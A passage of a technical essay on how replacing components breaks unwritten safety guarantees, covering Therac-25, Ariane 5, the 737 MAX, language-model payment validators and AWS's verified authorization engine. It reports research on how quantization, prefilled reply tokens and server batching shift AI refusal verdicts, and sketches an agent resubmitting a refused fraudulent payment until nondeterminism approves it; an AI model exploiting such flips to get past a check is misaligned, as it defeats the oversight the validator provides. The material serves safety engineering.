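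### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. This beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The essential guarantee was that the strong beam would never come on without the target and filter in place.

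*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the previous model, the Therac-20, provided this guarantee with independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented unsafe combinations. Its computer mainly added convenience to a machine that could work without one. For the Therac-25, AECL reused parts of the older software but decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The old software had been safe only because the hardware stopped the beam when the software was wrong, and AECL's engineers apparently did not know that the software had such errors.

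In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, but because of a programming error, the routine that set the beam detected changes only during the first part of that time. A different routine did respond to the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam came on with its X-ray settings and without the target or filter. The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. The same thing happened to another patient at the clinic in April, and he died within three weeks.

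These were two of six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A different software error caused the last one, and Leveson and Turner could not determine which errors caused the other three.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same error in his Therac-20. Fuses had been blowing and circuit breakers tripping on that machine since the centre acquired it, up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it and then not at all for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment data caused this by triggering the same error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, the error shut the machine down before any radiation reached a patient.

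AECL's tests were unlikely to find the error. The company tested the software mostly as part of the complete machine. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. But the error appeared only when somebody edited the data fast enough. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients before the first accident, and its physicist had to practise before he could trigger the error at will. Experience with the Therac-20 had not revealed the danger either, because on that machine the error only blew fuses. AECL's 1983 safety analysis nevertheless relied on testing and field experience to justify leaving out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without giving a reason.

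The missing sentence might have read, "The beam can come on only if a device independent of the control program confirms that the turntable matches the beam's settings." This leaves the choice of device open, but AECL could not have satisfied it by moving the check into the control program. A consultant recommended such a device in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and six months before the first Tyler accident, but AECL did not install one then.

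Whenever the device changes, engineers need to check again that its safety backups are independent of the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. An engineer can therefore replace a mechanical interlock with one that looks like hardware on the diagram but fails along with the program it is supposed to check.

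### An old navigation unit on Ariane 5

Ariane 5 was a new rocket when it first flew on 4 June 1996, but its designers had reused a navigation unit and its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. The unit measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Each rocket carried two identical units so that the main computer would still have usable data if one failed.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) describes software whose safety depended on how Ariane 4 flew. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot represent anything above 32,767. Engineers had examined such conversions and found seven variables that might cause an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal value, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these three were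 physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but their reasoning was hard to find in the project's documents and did not appear in the code.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, a value calculated from that speed became too large for the software to convert, and the backup navigation unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern. The computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, which caused the rocket to break up.

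The calculation that failed aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need this feature, but the project kept it to use the same software on both rockets, presumably because it had worked well.

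The specification also required a unit to shut down after any software error. This makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the second unit probably doesn't have the same fault. But here both units ran the same program on the same flight, so an error in one was likely to occur in the other. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board suggested that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates instead. As with the Bitcoin nodes, stopping was the wrong response to a failed calculation, because a rocket cannot fly safely without navigation data.

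The manufacturer tested the unit rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Simulations of complete flights could also have exposed the fault, but they used software models in place of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified and partly for technical reasons, such as the limited precision of the artificial signals. The board accepted the technical reasons as valid but still concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

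The board wanted every critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation". For this unit it could have read: *The unit supplies valid data only while the horizontal value stays below 32,768.* Ariane 4's engineers could have written that without knowing about any future rocket, and Ariane 5's engineers would then have had to compare it with their own trajectory. The board also recommended that the team identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it receives. That is much more work, because engineers have to find each assumption in the code or learn it from the people who wrote it.

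### The 737 MAX's growing trim function

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an existing airliner, with larger engines and a new function called MCAS. In some flight conditions, MCAS automatically moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The guarantee was that pilots could easily correct the aircraft if MCAS activated by mistake.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in which American and foreign authorities reviewed the certification, describes what this guarantee depended on. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice a malfunction and three to react, during which the stabiliser would move only $4 \times 0.27 = 1.08$ degrees. It also assumed that pilots would return the aircraft to balance after each false activation, so that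 several in a row would be no worse than one. These assumptions were written down, unlike the lock limit in Bitcoin. A less visible condition was that the safety analysis covered only high speeds, because the table of values MCAS used at that stage contained no others.

During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift, so it added low-speed values to the table. The safety analysis covered Revision C of the requirements, but the low-speed values came in with Revision D, and the aircraft was certified with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment.

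Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). On both flights, the stabiliser ended up far out of position after MCAS activated. The reviewers examined the certification and did not try to establish what caused the accidents. They raised the question of whether poor communication was partly to blame for the failure to consider how MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

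The problem didn't show up in the tests, for several reasons. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used it, though only with high-speed values. Nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it. Test pilots also know which malfunction to expect, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight. A false reading from the sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air could also set off other warnings, which would distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second allowance, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. After 8 seconds, the stabiliser would have moved 2.16 degrees.

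One requirement could have applied to every revision: *No false sensor reading may make MCAS move the stabiliser, in one activation or several, further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.* Anyone who added low-speed values would then have had to show that the requirement still held at low speeds. The reviewers thought that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, would probably have asked for a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if it had known the details of MCAS, and that the analysis would probably have revealed the danger. After the accidents, the FAA appointed an independent board to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

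### New faults and hidden faults

The latest change did not always introduce the fault. The Therac-20 already had the editing error, but hardware interlocks kept it harmless. Ariane 4 flew with the unprotected conversion, which was harmless on its gentler trajectory. In Bitcoin, the new database worked correctly, and the fault was in the old nodes still running beside it. In the 737 MAX, the low-speed values introduced behaviour that nobody had analysed, but the lack of protection against a false sensor reading did not come from them.

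Putting the old component back removes a fault that the new component introduced, but it only hides a fault that was already in the old system. When the two mining groups returned to version 0.7, the network agreed on one chain. But another block with many transactions could have split the network again, even if every node had run the old version, so the developers still had to patch the old software.

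Suppose the company's old payment service marks a token as used only after paying. Two simultaneous requests with the same token could both be paid, but the old service never handles two at once. The faster service runs the same code in eight parallel processes and soon pays a supplier twice. To locate the fault, an engineer can send the old code two simultaneous requests on a test system. If it also pays twice, the fault was already in the old code. Limiting the new service to one request at a time would then stop the double payments, but they could return if another engineer removed the limit to make the service faster.

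Failures in an old system sometimes reveal rules that nobody had written down. The Therac-20 in Chicago blew fuses, and some Bitcoin nodes ran out of locks a year before the split. Before replacing a component, an engineer can therefore review its refusals, restarts and unexplained errors, and ask what would have happened if the component had carried on. This will not find every rule, because some systems show no such failures. Ariane 4 had none in flight, and neither did the hosting platforms whose separate routing happened to protect Next.js applications.

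Isolation can also depend on a fact that nobody wrote down. For example, a laboratory might test AI agents in an environment that only a network setting separates from the internet. The failure belongs in this section if the isolation once worked and a later change removed it, but if the setting was wrong from the start, it is a configuration error.

Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody accidentally undoes those decisions in a later modification. In the old payment service, this could be one line beside the setting that limits it to a single request at a time: "Do not raise this until checking a token and marking it as used happen in one step." If the engineer who wrote the setting chose the limit deliberately, they can add that line in a minute. If the limit was just the default, nobody knew that the token check depended on it, so nobody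 could have written the line.

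## When the validator is a language model

Suppose one of the company's validators is a language model that reads the invoice and the supplier's emails and answers "approve" or "refuse". Only a page of instructions describes which payments it should approve, so nearly all of its behaviour is unwritten. The company will still have to replace it eventually, perhaps because the vendor withdraws the old version or a compressed copy needs only a quarter of the memory.

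### The step and the verdict

After such a change, an engineer can make two separate claims:

- No payment goes out without the validator's verdict.
- The validator reaches the same verdicts as before.

The theorem that Prifti and colleagues proved supports only the first claim, because the verdict still depends on the model.

The validator gives a verdict on each payment and its documents. If a new validator approves a fake invoice that the old one would have refused, every clause of the payment rule still holds.

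Adding "$g(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$" to the rule wouldn't help. It would prevent the company from correcting the old validator's mistakes, and nobody could check it for every possible email. Even the old validator might not meet this requirement when compared with itself, because a language model can return different verdicts on the same payment.

### From a payment to a verdict

A language model produces its verdict in several steps, and each kind of change enters at a particular one:

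1. Software inserts the payment record and emails into a prompt template, which contains the instructions and the markers that separate one part of the text from another.
2. A tokenizer turns this text into a list of whole numbers, one for each model token.
3. The model combines these numbers with its weights, the billions of values it learned in training, and computes a score for every possible next token. A new model has different weights. A lower-precision copy has rounded versions of the same weights.
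4. The hardware carries out the arithmetic in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together.
5. The serving software picks a token according to the scores and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Another program then extracts the verdict from the answer.

If the answer is a single token and the software always picks the token with the highest score, the validator approves when the margin between the two scores, $m = s_{\text{approve}} - s_{\text{refuse}}$, is positive. A change in any of the first four steps shifts $m$, and the verdict flips if $m$ changes sign.

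Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, model the shift caused by rounded weights as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of a flip is then

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, a payment with a margin of 0.1 has a 37% chance of getting the opposite verdict, and one with a margin of 0.6 has a chance of 2.3%. Close calls are therefore the most likely to change.

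The formula is only a rough guide. For models that give each answer a numerical score, it overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 combinations of model and rounding method. For models that give a verdict in words, like the payment validator, it underestimated the total in two of six combinations. In one of these, it predicted flips in 23.6% of decisions, but the actual figure was 37.6%.

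### A new model or a rounded one

Replacing the model changes every weight, so an engineer should expect different verdicts even when both models are good. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), two language models independently labelled 11,470 answers, for instance as refusals or compliance, and agreed on 89.9% of them. That was enough for the study's purpose, since the second model's labels changed none of the study's ten most worrying findings. But two payment validators with the same level of agreement would give different verdicts on about one payment in ten.

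Quantization, which rounds the model's weights, looks like a much smaller change. Developers often evaluate a model with 16-bit weights and then deploy it with 4-bit weights, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight. They usually check that the compressed model is about as accurate as the original.

Shewale and colleagues found that this check can miss a lot. They tested eight models that score answers and three that judge them in words, each with four methods of 4-bit rounding. The models had to pick the better answer in each of the 2,985 pairs in the RewardBench test set. Among the scoring models listed by size, rounding changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions, and generally changed fewer for larger models.

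One small model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, was right on 88.41% of pairs before rounding and 88.38% afterwards. But 119 of its decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. If the decisions had been about payments, a company that compared only accuracy would have seen almost no difference. Staff who kept double-checking the kinds of invoices the old validator tended to get wrong could miss the new errors.

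The changes don't always balance when somebody tries to deceive the model. Shewale and colleagues also tested models on 1,260 mathematics problems with persuasive wrong solutions. One rounding method made the models below 8 billion parameters easier to fool, with 146 decisions changing for the worse and 54 for the better. On a second family of models, a different method had the opposite effect.

A chat model's refusal of a harmful request is also a kind of verdict, and several studies have measured how rounding affects it. Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and number format across six models. In nine of these combinations, text quality improved or fell by no more than two percentage points, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in Llama-3.2-1B, whose score on one quality measure rose by 8 points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*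 (2026) reports a similar mismatch on medical questions. Of the five models it tested, Qwen2.5-7B had the most robust accuracy, but at 4 bits its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

Rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% before 4-bit rounding and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction on a different test. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the model continued with harmful content in 18.0% of cases before rounding and 24.2% after.

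Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random errors of equal size, had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of every original error reversed the effect. The change in refusals therefore came from the exact pattern of errors in that copy, which nobody can determine from the number of bits. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, did not shift refusals in either model. In Kadadekar's data, the same format changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, but one of the six copies in that format still failed his checks.

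Some reported changes are too small to interpret. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% on the English part of the MultiJail test, but the standard deviation was about 3 points. The measured change also depends on who or what labels the replies. Kaya measured a shift in Qwen2.5-3B of 6.2 points with a language model as judge, 11.0 with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and 19.4 with Kaya's own labels, which had a wide margin of error. The judge and the human labels differed mostly on replies cut off at a length limit, often just as the model began to comply. The judge tended to count a reply as compliance only if it contained the harmful content, whereas Kaya counted a clear beginning. A company that replaces one validator with another may also be changing the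 definition of a safe reply.

None of these studies tested payments, and most of the models were much smaller than those a company might choose for fraud checks, so the percentages don't carry over. Comparing individual verdicts is still worthwhile, because accuracy can stay the same while some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Templates and tokenizers

The text a prompt template produces can change without anybody editing the template. The template for Llama-3.2-3B includes a date, and Kaya had to keep that date constant to make different runs comparable. If a payment validator's template inserts today's date, the validator's input changes slightly every day.

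A change of model often comes with larger edits to the template. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested several safety classifiers and used one template for all of them except Llama Guard 3 and 4, which need their own start and end markers. The common template tells the classifier to assess only the last message and to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and both instructions affect the verdict. If a new template asks for an explanation first, a program that reads only the first line will miss the verdict.

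The opening words of an answer also affect the rest of it, and some templates supply them. Before rounding, Qwen2.5-3B complied with almost none of Kaya's harmful requests when it began its own reply, but with 18.0% when Kaya started the reply with eight tokens of a compliant one. Supplying those tokens is a much stronger intervention than an ordinary template edit, but an engineer who ends a template with "This payment is approved because" can still expect more approvals.

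A tokenizer usually comes in a separate file from the model's weights, which were trained with one particular numbering of tokens. If somebody pairs the weights with a different or altered file, the model processes different words from those in the email. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* recommends tracking the tokenizer's version, verifying the file when the system runs, and logging the tokens as well as the text. A classifier and the model it protects may also split the same text into different model tokens.

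A tokenizer can affect the verdict even after the model has finished writing. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), one program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The tokenizer of the model Yi-1.5-9B sometimes produced "I can not" instead, so the researchers had to make the program ignore spaces.

The program that extracts the verdict also determines what happens when an answer makes no sense. After one rounding method, 99.8% of Gemma-7B's answers on MultiJail were invalid, up from 0.2%. If a payment validator failed like this, a program that pays unless it finds "refuse" would let nearly all payments through, even though each had gone through a validation step. XACML's permit-biased enforcement point has the same default.

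### The same model on a busy server

Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how a model's answers can depend on other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch. For small batches, the software may split a long sum among several parts of the chip to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions and can change the result. Running the same batch again gives exactly the same result, but users can't control how busy the server is, so the results seem random to them.

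The company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times. It had set the software to always pick the highest-scoring token, which should give the same answer every time, but it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test with a smaller model, fixing the order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

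Refusals seem to change much less often than wording. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch size for three small models. A single reviewer examined 63 apparent changes and judged 17 to be real, about 0.16% of all cases. In an automated comparison of 15 models, rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on one type of server, 22 labels changed with the normal software and none changed when the order of additions was fixed.

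Rounding may increase this sensitivity. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, for one of three models, shuffling the order of 520 harmful requests changed 7 labels at 16-bit precision and 50 at 8-bit. The labels presumably changed because the order determined which requests shared a batch.

A rare flip in the validator's verdict is more serious if an agent can resubmit a refused request. Suppose the validator refuses a fraudulent payment in 992 of 1,000 runs and approves it in 8. If the runs are independent, an agent that submits the payment 100 times gets at least one approval with probability $1 - 0.992^{100}$, about 55%. The approval service can prevent this by storing the refusal and returning it whenever the same payment record is submitted again.

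Faults in the serving software can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September of that year:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
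- A faulty configuration on one type of chip sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A compiler bug on the same type of chip could remove the most probable token from consideration.

The last of these would be especially harmful in a payment validator. If "refuse" is the most probable answer and the software drops it, the validator may answer "approve" instead. The bug's history resembles that of the Therac-20's editing error. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation running at different precision, fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround in August 2025. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which failed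 only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and has strict standards for keeping them equivalent, yet its evaluations did not catch the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A validator that answers with one word cannot correct a mistake in later words. Anthropic did not report whether the faults affected any safety decisions.

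### Three validators or three copies

Companies can use several validators so that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Prifti and colleagues give a formula for the probability that all $K$ validators miss a defect. If $p$ is one validator's miss rate and $r$ the share of cases with a shared blind spot, then

$$P_{\text{all miss}} = r\,p + (1-r)\,p^K.$$

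With probability $r$, a bad payment is of a kind that all $K$ validators judge alike, and the probability that they all miss it is $p$. Otherwise they judge independently, and that probability is $p^K$. Each validator misses a bad payment with probability $p$ in both cases, so testing the validators one at a time gives no information about $r$.

For three validators that each miss 20% of bad payments, the results are:

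| Share of shared blind spots | Calculation | Bad payments missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ | $0.2^3$ | 0.8% |
| $r = 0.3$ | $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^3$ | 6.6% |
| $r = 1$ | $0.2$ | 20% |

Suppose the company uses three different models with $r = 0.3$, then replaces them with three copies of one model to simplify maintenance. If the copies receive the same prompt and always give the same answer, $r$ becomes 1. Every payment still gets three verdicts before any token exists, and each validator is as accurate as before, but about three times as many bad payments get through. Giving each copy different instructions might lower $r$ somewhat.

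The company might even see the change as an improvement. If each validator wrongly refuses 5% of good payments and one refusal is enough to stop a payment, three independent validators stop $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, of good payments. Three identical copies stop only 5%. Suppliers would complain less, and nobody would notice the missed fraud until later.

Adding more validators doesn't solve the problem either, because at $r = 0.3$ the miss rate can never fall below $r\,p$, which is 6%, however many the company adds. The company needs validators that make different mistakes, and it can't reliably identify them by product name. According to a table in *TRACE* (2026), the larger Llama Guard 3 and NemotronGuard are both built on Llama 3.1. ShieldGemma has a different base model, but it shares a training dataset with Llama Guard 3. Prifti and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour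 their own output when they act as judges, so switching the agent to the validator's model could also weaken the check, even if the validator doesn't change.

Prifti and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative, so the 6.6% is not a measurement of any real system. The formula assumes that all validators have the same miss rate, that on each bad payment they either all make the same decision or err independently, and that a single objection stops the payment. If two of three approvals were enough, even independent validators would let through 10.4% of bad payments instead of 0.8%.

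A company can estimate $r$ by giving all its validators the same set of known bad payments. If three validators each miss 20% of 500 bad payments, and 33 of those payments (6.6%) get past all three, then $r$ is about 0.3. But a fraudster who finds a kind of bad payment that all the validators miss will keep using it, so their miss rate may be far higher in use than in the test.

### What sameness can mean

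Two validators with equal accuracy can still disagree, and their accuracy scores don't show how often. Suppose that each judges 950 of 1,000 payments correctly. They never disagree if they make the same 50 mistakes, but they disagree on 100 payments, or 10%, if their mistakes don't overlap.

A more useful requirement limits how often the verdicts differ:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \neq g(x)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

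Here $D$ is the distribution the payments come from, such as the company's ordinary invoices, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest disagreement rate the company will accept.

A sample can support such a limit but can't prove that the rate is zero. If the validators disagreed on 0.1% of payments, the probability of seeing no disagreement in 3,000 independent samples would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. Finding none therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%. In general, the bound after $n$ samples without a disagreement is roughly $3/n$. This assumes the samples are independent, so 3,000 monthly invoices from the same ten suppliers would support only a much weaker bound.

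The bound also applies only to $D$. If one ordinary invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 3,000 contains about three frauds. Even if the validators agree on all three, they could still disagree on as much as 63% of frauds, by the same 95% standard. If they also agreed on every invoice in a separate sample of 300 known frauds, that limit would fall to 1%, but only for the kinds of fraud in the sample.

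The company may also want separate limits for the two ways the new validator can disagree with the old one. Refusing a few more good payments creates work for the accounts department, while approving payments the old validator refused may lose the company money. The specification could allow the first in 1% of cases and the second in 0.1%, and a person could review the second kind to see whether the old validator had been wrong.

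Small permitted differences add up over successive replacements. If the company changes its validator five times and each version disagrees with the one before on at most 0.1% of payments, the fifth replacement may disagree with the original on up to 0.5%. Confidence also falls, because five 95% bounds are only guaranteed to hold together with 75% confidence. Comparing each new version with the original validator's stored verdicts avoids the accumulation, as long as the stored payments still resemble the ones the company makes.

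## Showing that a replacement behaves the same

With a language model, a company can only limit how often the old and new verdicts differ. Most other decision software always gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers can aim for no differences. Amazon Web Services (AWS) aimed for this when it replaced the program that decides who may access what in its cloud.

### Replacing the AWS authorization engine

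*Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-year project on AWS's authorization engine. The engine receives a customer's policies and a request, such as a request to read a file. It returns "allow", "explicit deny" if a policy forbids the request, or "implicit deny" if no policy permits it. More than 200 services call it, about a billion times a second in total. After the engine had been in use for a decade, AWS's engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter decisions customers relied on.

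They therefore wanted a new engine that behaved exactly like the old one. They couldn't prove this directly, because the old engine was written in Java and the verification tools for Java struggled with its features. They built a chain of comparisons instead:

$$\text{old engine}\ \overset{\text{tests}}{\approx}\ \text{specification}\ \overset{\text{proof}}{=}\ \text{Dafny program}\ \overset{\text{compiler}}{\approx}\ \text{new Java engine}$$

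Only the middle link has a mathematical proof.

In the first phase, the engineers recovered a specification by reading the old engine's code and documentation. They wrote it as a simple program so that they could run it and the old engine on the same inputs. Completely random inputs would have been nearly useless, because a random request almost never matches a random policy and the engine denies it at once, so the engineers wrote generators that made matches likely. After about three person-months, their tests reached 72% of the code's branches and had revealed 13 differences. The engineers also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, for example that a policy denying a request overrides any policy allowing it. A failed proof could have exposed a mistake in the specification or unexpected behavior in the old engine.

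The specification was easy to read but slow, so the second phase produced a fast implementation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For example, the time the specification takes to match a file name against a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg" can grow exponentially with the length of the text, but in the fast version it grows at most quadratically. The engineers proved that each function in the implementation gives the same result as its counterpart in the specification for every input.

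The specification and proofs take up 11,570 lines, compared with 2,751 for the implementation. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days until the engineers made the proofs more robust. The proofs also rely on 1,557 lines of assumptions about how Java's standard libraries behave.

In the third phase, the engineers translated the Dafny program into Java. Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is hard to read, so they wrote another compiler whose output looks like ordinary handwritten code. The people who ran the old engine could then review the new one without learning Dafny. Nobody proved this compiler correct. The engineers tested it by comparing it with the standard compiler on random programs, and fixed the several bugs this exposed.

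### What live traffic revealed

The fourth phase was shadow testing. Throughout 2023, the new engine ran beside the old one on real requests, but only the old engine's answers took effect. The engineers compared the two engines' answers on 0.1% of requests at first and gradually raised this to 100% as mismatches became less frequent.

They found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, the engineers had left milliseconds out of the specification to simplify the proofs, reasoning that a policy change can take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But the old engine compared milliseconds. Suppose a policy allows access before 12:00:00.700 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.300. The old engine allows it. An engine that drops the milliseconds refuses it, because 12:00:00 is not before 12:00:00. If the same condition were in a policy that denies access,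 the new engine could let in somebody whom the old one kept out.

Other mismatches came from unusual wildcard patterns and the representation of Unicode text. The proofs could not have revealed any of them, because the Dafny program met its specification.

The eighth version agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ requests, and AWS put it into service in early 2024. AWS then ran the old engine as the shadow for another month, found no differences, and turned it off.

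At a billion requests a second, a thousand trillion comparisons cover less than 12 days of traffic, so a policy that matters only at the end of the tax year might not have come up. Even if the requests had been independent, the $3/n$ bound would allow about one different decision every four days at that volume. Real requests repeat a great deal, so the evidence about unusual ones is weaker still. The proofs help because they cover inputs that never occurred. For an unusual request, the main doubt is whether the specification describes the old engine correctly.

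The new engine is about three times as fast. Chakarov and colleagues report that average response times fell by 65% across all services. AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, a blog post from the year of the launch, gives a smaller gain of 50%. Some of the improvement came from optimizations that the engineers made during shadow testing and proved correct before deploying. None of these optimizations changed the engine's decisions.

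Later changes follow the same method. An engineer who only wants to make the engine faster has to prove that the new code meets the existing specification. To add a feature, the engineer first changes the specification, proves that the new version is compatible with the old one, and then proves that the code meets the new version.

### Cedar's two programs

The developers of Cedar, Amazon's policy language, rely on testing where the AWS engineers used proof. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model of the language in Lean and a much larger production version in Rust, both written by hand. The developers prove properties of the Lean model, then test every day whether the two programs give the same answers to millions of generated inputs. They also test the Rust program alone, for example by checking that printing a policy and reading it back gives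 the same policy.

| Method | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 found | The program that checks policies against a schema could run forever. |
| Comparison of Rust with Lean | 10 found | The Rust program accepted octal numbers in network addresses, and the Lean model did not. |
| Tests of the Rust program alone | 11 found | The formatter deleted some comments. |
| Neither kind of test | 9 missed | The Rust program handled the "in" operation incorrectly. |

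The octal fault could matter in a real policy. In octal, 010 means 8, so a program that accepts octal may treat the address 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1.

A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. In one case the error was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid way of writing network addresses. In another, the two programs measured the length of a text differently. "Müller" has six characters but takes seven bytes in UTF-8, and either number is a reasonable length. The developers removed the length function from the language because it confused users more than it helped them. If both programs had counted bytes, the tests would not have revealed this ambiguity.

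Of the nine missed faults, three were in functions that the tests never called, three involved malformed inputs that the generators didn't produce, and three needed particular inputs that the generators never happened to create. One of the last three was in the "in" operation, which is central to authorization because policies use it to check whether somebody belongs to a group. Another was the endless loop, which a proof exposed instead.

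Even tests that run every line of code may exercise it poorly. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false". Disselkoen and colleagues added a generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

*Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) reports that Cedar's developers don't release a version unless these tests pass. The developers also keep a reduced set of test cases from earlier runs, which has made it feasible to reimplement the whole authorization engine in Go. For newer tools that analyse policies, they require proofs as well as tests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) points out that mistakes in such tools are hard to catch by testing alone.

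Chakarov and colleagues argue that their own method gives more assurance that the production code matches its specification. But Cedar was a new language, so its developers had no old engine to imitate, and they did not have to write a compiler to get readable production code.

### Test cases that random inputs miss

Some inputs are so rare that a random test will practically never include them. A conformance suite, such as EBL-Core's test vectors, is a fixed collection of inputs with known correct answers that developers can run on any implementation. Wycheproof is a large suite for cryptographic software, built around known vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes using it to find five vulnerabilities, two of them serious, in elliptic, a JavaScript library with more than 10 million downloads a week.

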